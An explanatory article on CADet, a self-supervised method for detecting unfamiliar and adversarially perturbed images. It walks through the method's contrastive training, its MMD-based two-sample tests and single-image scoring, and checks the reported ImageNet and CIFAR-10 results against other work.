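# CADet: detecting unfamiliar and adversarial images without labels

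## Unfamiliar inputs and learning without labels

CADet (Contrastive Anomaly Detection) is a method for detecting images unlike those an image classifier was trained on. Charles Guille-Escuret, Pau Rodriguez, David Vazquez, Ioannis Mitliagkas and Joao Monteiro, of ServiceNow Research and the Quebec AI institute Mila, presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. It is meant to detect both objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes and images that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier err. They claim that it detects altered images better than earlier detectors on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and that it performs about as well as specialised methods on objects from unknown classes. It needs no labels and no examples of the images it has to detect.

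Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues first posted *CADet* as a preprint in October 2022, with "Anomaly Detection" in the full title where the published version has "Out-Of-Distribution Detection". At a NeurIPS workshop the same year, Guille-Escuret, Rodríguez and colleagues presented the half of the material that compares whole sets of images, under the title *Contrastive Self-supervision Defines General-Purpose Similarity Functions*. The main NeurIPS conference accepted the full paper in September 2023, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues last revised the preprint in December 2024. Mitliagkas, a professor at the Université de Montréal, is the fourth of the five authors. He lists Guille-Escuret on his web page as one of his PhD students, and Monteiro as someone he worked with but did not supervise.

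### When no label fits

An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, and every input comes out with one of them. For each label the network computes a raw score, called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the labels are cat, dog and car, and a photograph gets the logits 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into a probability of about 94% for cat. A photograph of a teapot gets −6, −9 and −10. These logits are all far lower, but the gaps between them are the same, so the probability of cat is again about 94%. There is no label for "none of these", so a high probability only means that one label's logit is well above the others.

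This does no harm as long as the inputs resemble the training data. Standard machine learning aims to handle new samples from the same distribution as the training set, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Handling Out-of-distribution Data in the Open World*, call in-distribution data. An input from any other distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). Deployed systems eventually receive such inputs, and in driving or medical imaging a confident wrong label can be dangerous.

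One response is to make the classifier more accurate on unfamiliar data. This is called out-of-distribution generalisation, and Mitliagkas had worked on it before CADet. Mitliagkas (2021), in *Main research contributions*, describes it as the setting in which test examples come from a different distribution than the training examples. Isabela Albuquerque and Monteiro led one project in which the researchers trained a network on several known domains so that its internal description of an image would not depend on the domain. According to Mitliagkas, in *Projects*, the result holds for any mixture of the training domains. Many inputs do not come from such a mixture, so the guarantee does not cover them.

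Detecting unusual inputs is a more modest goal than classifying them correctly, but it lets the system refuse to answer or call a human. Guille-Escuret and colleagues grant that high accuracy under every meaningful shift would be better, and turn to detection because that accuracy is so hard to achieve. Accuracy also cannot help, even in principle, when the object in the picture has no label on the list, because every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

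### Two kinds of anomaly

A photograph of a wild plant that none of ImageNet's classes covers is an example of an unseen class. The paper uses a subset of the nature-photography dataset iNaturalist containing only plant species that do not overlap with ImageNet. Such a picture is sharp, ordinary and unaltered, but the classifier has no class for what it shows.

An adversarial image, by contrast, starts as a normal photograph of, say, a dog, which the classifier labels correctly. An attacker then computes which direction of change in each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, and moves each pixel a tiny step that way. The CADet paper uses a version called PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes 50 such steps of 0.002 and keeps every pixel within 0.02 of its original value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary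 image file. A person still sees the same dog, and "dog" is still the correct label, but the classifier now gives a different one.

The plant image has unfamiliar content and natural pixels, while the dog image has familiar content and a pixel pattern that no camera would produce, so it isn't obvious why one measurement should detect both.

### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

A detector gives each image an anomaly score and flags any image whose score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD images but also flags more normal ones. The share of normal images that the detector flags is its false alarm rate.

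Because the threshold is a choice, researchers mostly evaluate the score by itself, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a random OOD image gets a more anomalous score than a random normal one. Suppose four normal images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD images score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD image has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 83. A perfect detector gets 100 and random guessing gets 50. With a threshold of 0.35, the detector in this example would catch all three OOD images but also flag one of the four normal images, a false alarm rate of 25%.

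Much of the literature also reports FPR@95, the percentage of OOD images accepted as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images. If 40 of 100 OOD images are accepted at that threshold, FPR@95 is 40. Lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" means "accepted as normal". Guille-Escuret and colleagues instead use FPR for the false alarm rate, which is always 5% at the FPR@95 threshold.

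None of these figures depends on how rare anomalies are, but their rarity matters a great deal in practice. If one image in a thousand is OOD and the false alarm rate is 5%, the system raises about fifty false alarms for every OOD image it receives.

### Why not train on examples of the anomalies?

Most detectors compute their score from the logits, the softmax probabilities or the network's features (the list of numbers it uses to describe an image before picking a label). Different shifts push these quantities in different directions. For example, CSI, a detector that Tack and colleagues published in 2020, treats a long feature vector as a sign of a normal image, which works well for detecting unseen classes. But adversarial changes typically make the vector longer, as Guille-Escuret and colleagues point out, so an attacked image can look more normal by this measure than the original.

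Most work on adversarial detection collects some attacks and tunes the detector on them. Such a detector can perform much worse without those examples. A 2019 detector by Hu and colleagues uses attacked images to set its parameters, and reaches an average AUROC of 82.18 over three attacks on ImageNet. When the CADet paper sets the same parameters from clean images only, the average falls to 65.67. The difference measures how much this one detector relied on seeing attacks in advance. It doesn't measure how a detector tuned on one attack would do against a different one, which is closer to what a deployed system faces, but it gives little reason to expect good results.

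Some earlier researchers had tried to detect both kinds of anomaly together. CADet says they either kept to narrow fields, such as scans for a specific disease, or tested on datasets that are easy to tell apart because their classes have little in common, such as small photographs of animals and vehicles versus house numbers.

The phrase "fully self-supervised" in CADet's title means that the network learns without labels for the normal images, such as "dog", and that the method uses no OOD examples to train the network or to tune the detector afterwards. It does need a set of images known to be normal. ImageNet's makers gathered their photographs class by class, so human labelling still helped to decide what counts as normal, although the network never uses the labels.

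### Learning by comparing altered copies

Without labels, the network needs another task to learn from. In contrastive learning, the task is to recognise two altered copies of the same image among copies of many other images. CADet uses SimCLRv2, a training recipe Chen and colleagues published in 2020.

Training uses batches of 1,024 images. A program makes two copies of every image, altering each at random. It crops each copy to between 8% and 100% of the original area. It mirrors and blurs the copy with probability 0.5 each, shifts its colours with probability 0.8 and turns it grey with probability 0.2. One copy of a dog photograph might be a blurred close-up of an ear, and the other the whole scene in odd colours.

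Each copy then passes through the backbone, which turns it into 2,048 features, and through a smaller network on top, the projection head, which reduces those to 128 numbers. Call the results for image $i$ $z_i^{(0)}$ and $z_i^{(1)}$. To compare two such vectors, the authors use cosine similarity, the inner product divided by both lengths:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\langle x, y\rangle}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

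Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. For example, if one copy has the vector (3, 4) and its partner has (4, 3), their inner product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) leaves the similarity at 0.96, because cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, the quantity that causes CSI's trouble with attacks.

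The loss is the number that training tries to make small:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \frac{e^{s(z_i^{(0)},\,z_i^{(1)})/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(z_i^{(0)},\,z_j^{(1)})/\tau} + \sum_{j\neq i} e^{s(z_i^{(0)},\,z_j^{(0)})/\tau}}$$

The fraction is again a softmax, but over images instead of labels. The numerator contains the similarity between the two copies of image $i$. The denominator contains the similarities between the first copy and every other copy in the batch, including its partner, which makes 2,047 candidates for $N$ = 1,024. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right partner from those candidates. To reduce the loss, each training step changes the network so that partners become more alike and copies of different images become less alike.

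The temperature $\tau$, which the authors set to 0.1, controls how sharply the formula separates candidates with close similarities. If the example above also included a copy of some other image at (0, 5), its similarity to (3, 4) would be 20/25 = 0.8, compared with the partner's 0.96. With only these two candidates, a temperature of 1 would give the right partner a probability of 54%. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies every similarity by ten, which raises the probability to 83%. Small differences in similarity therefore have a large effect on the probability, and the images that most resemble the partner have the largest effect on training.

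CADet uses a ResNet-50, a standard image network of moderate size, as its backbone and trains it on ImageNet for 800 epochs, or passes through the whole collection. The training follows SimCLRv2 as closely as the available hardware, eight V100 graphics processors, allows. The learning rate rises linearly to a peak of 1.2 over the first 40 epochs, then falls along a cosine curve. CADet tests no larger network because contrastive training requires a lot of computation.

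After training, CADet discards the projection head and compares images by the cosine similarity of the 2,048 backbone features, with no fine-tuning on labels. Discarding the head is common practice because its output tends to lose details, such as colour, that the alterations change. The loss therefore doesn't directly optimise the similarity CADet uses. It acts on the head's 128 numbers, and training on these also makes the backbone's features useful for comparison.

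The authors argue that learning without labels should help detect anomalies because adversarial attacks aim at a classifier's labels, and a network that never learned labels is a different sort of target. They also expect the network to match copies of an image better on the kind of data it trained on than on other data. Results with other researchers' detectors only partly support this reasoning. Putting the detector by Hu and colleagues on the contrastive backbone instead of a supervised one (trained with labels) raised its average AUROC against attacks from 82.18 to 89.39 with tuning, and from 65.67 to 73.54 without. But two other detectors got slightly worse, and a third improved by only about one and a half points. The benefit of a contrastive backbone therefore depends largely on how the detector uses its features.

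Contrastive training can also lead a network to rely on the background, which is often as useful as the object for telling one photograph from a thousand others. Nothing in the loss favours the object. Guille-Escuret and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is worse with contrastive training than with labels. The network may fail to detect an unknown plant species, for example, if the plant is photographed against the grass and leaves common in ImageNet pictures.

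## Testing whether two sets of images share a source

Before scoring single images, Guille-Escuret and colleagues used the contrastive backbone for two-sample testing, which means deciding whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. This is easier than scoring single images because averaging over a set removes much of the variation in what individual images show.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

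The authors measure how far apart two distributions are with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a function $k(x,y)$, called a kernel, that gives the similarity of two samples. Let $X$ and $X'$ be independent draws from a distribution $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ independent draws from $Q$. With $E$ for the average over such draws,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = E[k(X,X')] + E[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,E[k(X,Y)]$$

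The first two terms are the average similarities within $P$ and within $Q$, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is 0.

The kernel here is the cosine similarity of the backbone's features. Once every feature vector has length 1, cosine similarity is just the inner product, and the average inner product of two independent vectors is the inner product of their averages. Writing $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ for the mean scaled vectors,

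$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \langle \mu_P,\mu_P\rangle + \langle \mu_Q,\mu_Q\rangle - 2\langle \mu_P,\mu_Q\rangle = \lVert \mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2$$

So the comparison measures the distance between two average feature vectors. Suppose there are only two features. Half of $P$ lies at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), so its mean is (0.5, 0.5), while all of $Q$ lies at (0.6, 0.8). The means differ by 0.1 in the first feature and 0.3 in the second, which gives a squared MMD of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

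This also means that the MMD can be 0 for two different distributions. For example, if half of $P$ is at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), while half of $Q$ is at (0, 1) and half at (0, −1), the distributions have no point in common, but both means are (0, 0) and the MMD is 0. With some kernels, called characteristic, the MMD is 0 only if the distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and so is the kernel that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) built from a neural network in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*. Cosine similarity is not, but this is not necessarily a disadvantage, because a kernel that ignores unimportant features can detect more with a limited number of samples, as Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023) point out in *MMD-FUSE*. Still, when a cosine-based test finds no difference, the sets may differ in some way that doesn't change the mean.

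In practice nobody knows $P$ and $Q$, only $n$ samples from each. The authors use an estimate that leaves out the similarity of each sample to itself:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i\neq j} \big[k(X_i,X_j) - 2\,k(X_i,Y_j) + k(Y_i,Y_j)\big]$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but it can be far off in any one case. In the first example above, with two samples from each distribution, the estimate is 0.8 a quarter of the time, 0.4 a quarter of the time and −0.4 the other half. The average is 0.10, which is the true value, but no single estimate is close to it.

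### How large is large?

Because the estimate is noisy, a positive value doesn't establish that the sources differ. A permutation test estimates how large a value chance alone would produce. It pools the $2n$ samples, shuffles them, splits them into two new sets of $n$ and computes the estimate again, repeating this 500 times. If both original sets come from the same source, the original grouping is just another random grouping, so its value should not be unusually large compared with the shuffled ones.

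Suppose $c$ of the 500 shuffled values are at least as large as the observed one. The authors report the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + 500}$$

and conclude that the sources differ if $p$ is below 0.05. The added 1s count the observed value as a member of its own comparison group. With identical sources, and no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks, so the chance that at most $c$ shuffled values reach it is exactly $(c+1)/501$. The smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. The 2020 test by Liu and colleagues uses $c$ divided by the number of shuffles, which can give a p-value of 0 even when the sources are identical. The correction is right but has no effect on the results below: with 500 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, both formulas reject in exactly the same cases, when $c$ is 24 or less.

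When the sources are the same, the estimate for large sets approaches a weighted sum of squared normal variables, shifted to have mean zero, as Liu and colleagues explain. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that it follows a normal distribution. The error is harmless because the permutation test doesn't assume a particular distribution.

The test requires that shuffling leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged when both sets come from the same source. Biggs and colleagues highlight a theorem showing that this condition alone keeps the false rejection rate at or below the threshold, whatever quantity the test computes. A backbone trained beforehand on other images satisfies the condition because it treats both sets alike.

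### MMD with clean calibration

The authors also propose a variant, MMD-CC (MMD with Clean Calibration), for cases where one source is known to be normal. It works as follows:

1. Draw two separate sets of $n$ images from the normal data, and take the $n$ images to be tested.
2. Compute the MMD estimate between the first clean set and the tested set.
3. Pool the two clean sets, split the pool at random into halves and compute the estimate between the halves. Repeat this 500 times.
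4. Compute the p-value from these reference values with the same formula as before.

MMD-CC needs twice as many normal images, but it keeps the tested images out of the reference splits. According to the CADet paper, this is useful because splitting a mixed pool adds variance, which matters when sets are small.

The paper's argument for its p-value formula is incomplete. It relies on the observed value and each reference value having the same distribution when the sources are identical, which is true. But the formula also requires the observed value to be exchangeable with the reference values, meaning that every ordering of the 501 numbers is equally likely. If all 500 reference values were copies of a single random number, and the observed value were a separate draw from the same distribution, the observed value would exceed all 500 half of the time. The test would then wrongly reject in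 half of all cases. In MMD-CC the reference values aren't copies, but they all come from one pool of clean images, and the observed value depends on images outside that pool.

A small example shows that this can matter. Suppose a source produces two kinds of image, A and B, equally often. Two images have similarity 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 if not, and each set has two images. If the first clean set is AA and the tested set is BB, the estimate is 2. If the second clean set contains at least one A, the clean pool has three or four As, and every split of it gives 0. No reference value reaches 2, so MMD-CC rejects, although all six images have the same source. Including the case with A and B swapped, the probability of this false rejection is 1/2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/32, or 9.4%, nearly twice the intended 5%. The ordinary test does not reject here. It shuffles AA and BB together, and a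 third of the shuffles restore the original grouping, so the p-value is about a third.

The problem should fade with large sets, since any two large clean pools give similar reference values, but MMD-CC is meant for small sets. Running it many times on two clean sets and counting the rejections would test it directly, but the CADet paper reports no such false rejection rate. Other papers do report this rate. In *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026) ran every method in their comparison 1,000 times on samples from the same source, and the rejection rates stayed between 3.4% and 6.1% at a threshold of 5%.

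### CIFAR-10 against its replica

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved as a test set. Researchers had used those test images for years to decide which models to keep, so the models might have come to fit that particular set. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, gathered about 2,000 new images from the same parent collection. They matched the proportions of the original search keywords, so that stealth bombers, for instance, were as common among the aeroplanes as in the original. One author picked candidates using the original labelling instructions, and another reviewed them.

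All 30 models that Recht and colleagues tried did worse on the new set, which became known as CIFAR-10.1. Typical networks fell from about 93% accuracy to 85%, and the best from 97% to 93%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the best ones increased their lead, which overfitting to the old test set would not produce. They therefore suspected that, despite their care, the new images came from a slightly different distribution.

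This makes the pair a hard test for MMD, as the two sets have the same classes and neither contains attacks. Guille-Escuret and colleagues drew random subsets of both and recorded how often each test rejected at the 0.05 threshold:

| Images per set | MMD, contrastive features | MMD-CC, contrastive features | MMD, supervised features | MMD-CC, supervised features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
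| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.870 |
| 200 | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.305 | 0.298 |
| 100 | 0.325 | 0.304 | 0.135 | 0.131 |
| 50 | 0.154 | 0.150 | 0.103 | 0.096 |

The paper mentions 100 samplings, but a rate of 0.997 cannot come from 100 yes-or-no results, so the table must be based on more runs. The runs are also not independent. CIFAR-10.1 has barely more than 2,000 images, so at the largest sample size every run tests nearly the same ones.

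CADet's main comparison is with the 2020 deep-kernel test, which rejected a shared source in 74.4% of cases. The paper lists that figure under 2,000 images, but Liu and colleagues trained the kernel on 1,000 images from each set and tested on the remaining 1,031. The contrastive features therefore do better with half as many test images. As the paper acknowledges, they also had a large advantage because their network had already been trained on ImageNet, while the earlier methods used no outside data.

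The comparison between the two backbones is better evidence about contrastive learning, because only the features differ. With contrastive features, the test rejects about as often on 100 images as it does with supervised features on 200. The table omits a stronger earlier result from *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which trained its kernels on related tasks made from CIFAR-10's labelled training images. Its best method reached a rejection rate of about 0.73 with 500 test images and 0.26 to 0.28 with 200. That is below the table's results for supervised features and far below those for contrastive features.

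Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude from the result that the two sets have different distributions, which is well supported. They also call this difference "likely the primary explanation" for the drop in accuracy, but the test cannot show that. It compares only the images, without labels or any classifier's predictions, and would also detect a difference in some detail of colour or compression that affects no classifier. Linking the difference to the drop in accuracy would require identifying what differs between the sets and showing that the extra errors result from it.

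Recht and colleagues had tested some explanations themselves. When they added 1,010 of the new images to one network's training data, its accuracy on the rest of the new set rose from 84.9% to only 85.1% in one attempt and 85.4% in another. They read this as evidence against a large shift, although 1,010 images are few compared with the 50,000 original training images. Near-duplicates of training images in the old test set could explain at most one percentage point of the accuracy gap. A small shift remains a plausible cause, but its nature is unknown.

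Later tests have also improved on the 2020 result without outside data. Biggs and colleagues report that MMD-FUSE, which combines many simple kernels, rejected the hypothesis of a shared source in 93.7% of 1,000 repetitions with 2,021 images per set. The newer test by English and colleagues beats MMD-FUSE on small images of handwritten digits, but they did not try it on the CIFAR pair. For checking a model in use, the question in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) is more useful than whether two sources are identical, because with enough images a test will detect differences too small to matter.

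### Sets of 3 to 20 images

The authors then tried much smaller sets, with ImageNet as the normal data. The suspect sets contained plants from iNaturalist, images from ImageNet-O (a collection of unseen classes chosen to be difficult) or PGD attacks. They drew pairs of clean sets 5,000 times and measured by AUROC how well the tests separated these from pairs with one suspect set. The results for PGD were:

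| Images per set | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, contrastive features | 35.2 | 53.8 | 86.6 | 98.8 |
| MMD-CC, contrastive features | 70.5 | 84.0 | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| MMD, supervised features | 20.0 | 22.5 | 33.0 | 57.5 |
| MMD-CC, supervised features | 57.4 | 61.3 | 70.5 | 85.8 |

With three images, ordinary MMD has an AUROC of 35.2, which is worse than guessing because it usually ranks the attacked set as the more normal one. The paper doesn't explain why. Clean calibration and contrastive features both help a great deal here. But AUROC involves no threshold, so these figures don't show whether MMD-CC's p-values are correct.

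MMD and MMD-CC perform almost equally well on ImageNet-O. With contrastive features, they score 64.3 and 65.3 with three images, and 97.6 and 97.7 with twenty. The plant images are easier. With only three of them, MMD-CC scores 95.4 using contrastive features and 98.0 using supervised ones. The paper attributes these high scores to the set containing only plants, which makes its images unusually similar to each other. By the same logic, five ordinary ImageNet photographs of dogs might also be flagged when compared with five drawn from all thousand classes. The same could happen with images from a fixed camera, which are routinely this uniform.

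Guille-Escuret and colleagues call the approach "unpractical for real-world applications" because it needs a set of images that all come from the same distribution. A deployed classifier more often receives a single odd image among normal ones, which MMD detects poorly. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a set comes from $Q$ and the rest from $P$, the mean moves only $\varepsilon$ of the way towards $\mu_Q$, so the squared MMD is $\varepsilon^2$ times what it would be for a set entirely from $Q$, or 1/400 of that value if one image in twenty comes from $Q$.

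## Scoring a single image

CADet applies the comparison of sets to a single image by making a set of 50 randomly altered copies of it. It measures how similar these copies are to each other and to altered copies of normal images. The network was trained to match copies of ImageNet photographs, so copies that match poorly suggest an anomaly.

### From 50 copies to a score

Each copy is a random crop covering 75% of the image's area, mirrored with probability 0.5. CADet omits the blurring and colour changes that it uses in training. The backbone turns each copy into 2,048 features, and CADet scales this vector to length 1. Call the results $u_1, \dots, u_n$, with $n$ = 50. In-similarity is the average cosine similarity between two different copies:

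$$m^{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \langle u_i, u_j \rangle$$

For out-similarity, CADet takes 300 clean ImageNet images that the network did not train on and makes 50 copies of each. It then averages the similarity between the test image's copies and these 15,000 stored ones, whose scaled vectors are $v_j^{(k)}$:

$$m^{\mathrm{out}} = \frac{1}{300\,n^2} \sum_{k=1}^{300} \sum_{i,j} \langle u_i, v_j^{(k)} \rangle$$

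Guille-Escuret and colleagues print the divisor in the first formula as $n(n+1)$, which must be a slip. With 50 copies, it would limit in-similarity to 49/51, or 0.961, but they report an average of 0.972 on clean images. The slip doesn't change how images are ranked, because multiplying in-similarity by a constant also multiplies the weight described below, and therefore the whole score, by the same constant.

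Both quantities depend only on the average of the copies' scaled vectors. If $\bar u$ is this average and $\bar v$ is the average of the stored vectors, then

$$m^{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{n\lVert \bar u \rVert^2 - 1}{n-1}, \qquad m^{\mathrm{out}} = \langle \bar u, \bar v \rangle$$

In-similarity therefore depends only on the length of $\bar u$, which is 1 if all copies have the same vector and gets shorter as the vectors differ more. For example, two copies with vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. Their average is (0.9, 0.3), with a squared length of 0.9, and the formula gives 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. On real images, the length of $\bar u$ is nearly always close to 1, so out-similarity mostly depends on how closely the directions of $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ match.

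A running detector therefore needs to store only $\bar v$, a list of 2,048 numbers, although the paper describes storing features for all 300 images. This also means that out-similarity measures how close an image is to the average ImageNet photograph, so a normal picture from an unusual ImageNet class can get a low value.

Clean images vary much more in out-similarity than in in-similarity, so a plain sum would mostly reflect out-similarity. To prevent this, CADet computes both quantities for 2,000 further clean images and chooses a weight $\gamma$ that gives the two terms equal variance. With the variances in the paper,

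$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m^{\mathrm{in}})}{\mathrm{Var}(m^{\mathrm{out}})}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.000083}{0.0017}} \approx 0.22$$

The score is $m^{\mathrm{in}} + \gamma\, m^{\mathrm{out}}$, and a low score indicates an anomaly. Choosing $\gamma$ so that the two terms have equal variance is a reasonable default when nobody knows which anomalies to expect, but it may not be the best weighting for a particular kind of anomaly.

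Finally, CADet ranks the test image among the same 2,000 clean images. If $c$ of them have a lower score, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + 2000}$$

If 40 of the 2,000 images score lower, for instance, $p$ is 41/2001, or about 0.02. Flagging every image with a p-value of at most 0.05 gives an average false alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate depends on which 2,000 images the user chose, and typically differs from 5% by about half a percentage point.

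This p-value avoids the problem with MMD-CC, because CADet scores the test image and each of the 2,000 clean images separately and in the same way. The weight comes from the clean images alone, but estimating one number from 2,000 images introduces very little error. The false alarm rate stays at 5% only if normal images in use come from the same source as the calibration images. It can be much higher if, for example, a new camera produces slightly different pictures.

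### Why CADet adds where MMD subtracts

MMD subtracts the similarity between two sets from the similarity within them. CADet adds the two instead, because copies of one photograph always resemble each other far more than they resemble other photographs, so MMD would be large even for a normal image. With an average in-similarity of 0.972 and an average similarity of 0.321 between clean images, the squared MMD would be 0.972 + 0.321 − 2 × 0.321 = 0.651.

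For a PGD image, the paper's averages give 0.954 + 0.321 − 2 × 0.306 = 0.663. The attack lowers both in-similarity and out-similarity. In this formula, the drop in in-similarity reduces the result by 0.018, and the drop in out-similarity raises it by 0.030. The net increase of 0.012 would be hard to notice, since clean images vary by about 0.08. CADet adds the two similarities instead, so both drops lower the score. It leaves out the similarity among the stored images, which is the same for every test image.

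### What each term detects

Guille-Escuret and colleagues report the average of both quantities for clean images, two collections of unseen classes and three attacks. Besides PGD they used FGSM (fast gradient sign method), which changes pixels in a single step of 0.05, and CW (Carlini–Wagner), which limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. The drops below are in standard deviations of the clean images, about 0.009 for in-similarity and 0.041 for out-similarity:

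| Images | In-similarity | Drop | Out-similarity | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 0.972 | – | 0.321 | – |
| iNaturalist plants | 0.967 | 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.969 | 0.3 | 0.275 | 1.1 |
| PGD | 0.954 | 2.0 | 0.306 | 0.4 |
| CW | 0.954 | 2.0 | 0.302 | 0.5 |
| FGSM | 0.948 | 2.6 | 0.311 | 0.2 |

The network matches copies of an ImageNet-O image almost as well as copies of a normal one, but the image is further from the ImageNet average. An attacked image stays fairly close to that average, but its copies match less well. CADet can detect both kinds of anomaly because it combines two measurements, each of which responds mainly to one kind. The plant images lower both measurements, but only slightly.

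These averages don't fully explain how well CADet performs. If the two terms were independent and normally distributed, the reported means and variances would give an AUROC of about 85 for PGD, but the paper reports 94.88. Either the distributions aren't normal, or the terms tend to vary in opposite directions, which would make their sum vary less than if they were independent.

*CSI*, the earlier contrastive detector by Tack, Mo and colleagues, also scores altered copies of an image. It multiplies each copy's similarity to the nearest training image by the length of the copy's feature vector, then averages the results over many copies. *CSI* also trains its network to treat an image rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as a different image, which improves detection of unseen classes. Comparing with the nearest training image instead of the average helps with unusual classes, since a picture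 needs only one similar training image to look normal. CADet couldn't do this because its 300 stored images cover at most 300 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that CSI is poorly suited to detecting attacks because it never compares the copies of an image with each other. Their averages support this, since attacks lower in-similarity more than any other quantity. CSI's reliance on feature length also weakens it against attacks. Tack and colleagues designed CSI to detect unseen classes and tested it on small images and on 30 ImageNet classes, so their results can't be compared directly with CADet's.

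### Results on unseen classes

The iNaturalist test set consists of 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species. ImageNet-O has 2,000 images, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues selected to be difficult (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They removed the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes from the larger ImageNet-22K collection, ran a ResNet-50 classifier on the rest, kept images that it confidently assigned to one of its own classes, and picked clear ones by hand. For example, ImageNet has a triceratops class, and ImageNet-O contains similar-looking images of *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) found that 20.2% of a sample of ImageNet-O images do show ImageNet objects, compared with 2.5% for the plants.

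The strongest earlier detector in the CADet paper is ViM (virtual-logit matching; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022). ViM finds the main directions in which the features of training images vary. The residual of a new feature vector is the part that lies outside these directions. ViM turns the length of the residual into an extra logit for an imaginary class, "none of these", and uses that class's softmax probability as the anomaly score.

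The cat and teapot from the first section show why this helps. The cat's logits were 4, 1 and 0, the teapot's were −6, −9 and −10, and softmax gave both a 94% probability of being a cat. Adding a logit of 3 for "none of these" gives that option a probability of 26% for the cat and over 99.9% for the teapot. ViM would usually widen the gap further, since unfamiliar images tend to have longer residuals.

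The table shows AUROC for CADet and four other detectors, first with a supervised backbone and then with CADet's contrastive one. MSP uses the highest softmax probability, and Mahalanobis uses the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features vary. Residual uses only the length of the residual.

| Detector | Supervised: iNaturalist | Supervised: ImageNet-O | Average | Contrastive: iNaturalist | Contrastive: ImageNet-O | Average |
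|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.58 | 56.13 | 72.36 | 76.93 | 54.09 | 65.51 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.48 | 80.15 | 84.82 | 72.60 | 76.49 | 74.55 |
| Residual | 84.63 | 81.15 | 82.89 | 78.60 | 80.99 | 79.80 |
| ViM | 89.26 | 81.02 | 85.14 | 72.17 | 85.11 | 78.64 |
| CADet | 95.28 | 70.73 | 83.01 | 83.42 | 82.29 | 82.86 |

With contrastive features, as intended, CADet averages 82.86, about two points below ViM with supervised features. The paper's description of their performance as comparable is fair, especially since ViM needs labels. The supervised results for the other detectors are identical to those Wang and colleagues published for ResNet-50d, a modified ResNet-50, so small differences may partly come from the network.

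CADet scores 82.29 on ImageNet-O, slightly better than any detector using supervised features, but the dataset puts those detectors at a disadvantage. It contains only images that a supervised ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so MSP, which measures that confidence, does little better than guessing. The disadvantage extends beyond supervised backbones. MSP does just as badly on contrastive features with a classification layer on top, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that the images also fool networks they had not used to select them.

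Giving every detector the contrastive backbone makes the comparison more equal. ViM then reaches 85.11 on ImageNet-O, almost three points more than CADet, so CADet's score is not the best use of these features on that test set. But ViM falls to 72.17 on the plants, and CADet has the best average by about three points, even though most of the other detectors had some help from a classification layer trained with ImageNet's labels. Most of these detectors were designed for supervised features, though, and someone choosing a detector would compare each at its best. By that standard, ViM and Mahalanobis remain ahead.

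CADet does poorly on the plant images only when it uses contrastive features. With a supervised network, the same score reaches 95.28 on these images, nearly five points above the next best detector in the paper. The authors suspect that the contrastive network's reliance on backgrounds causes the weakness.

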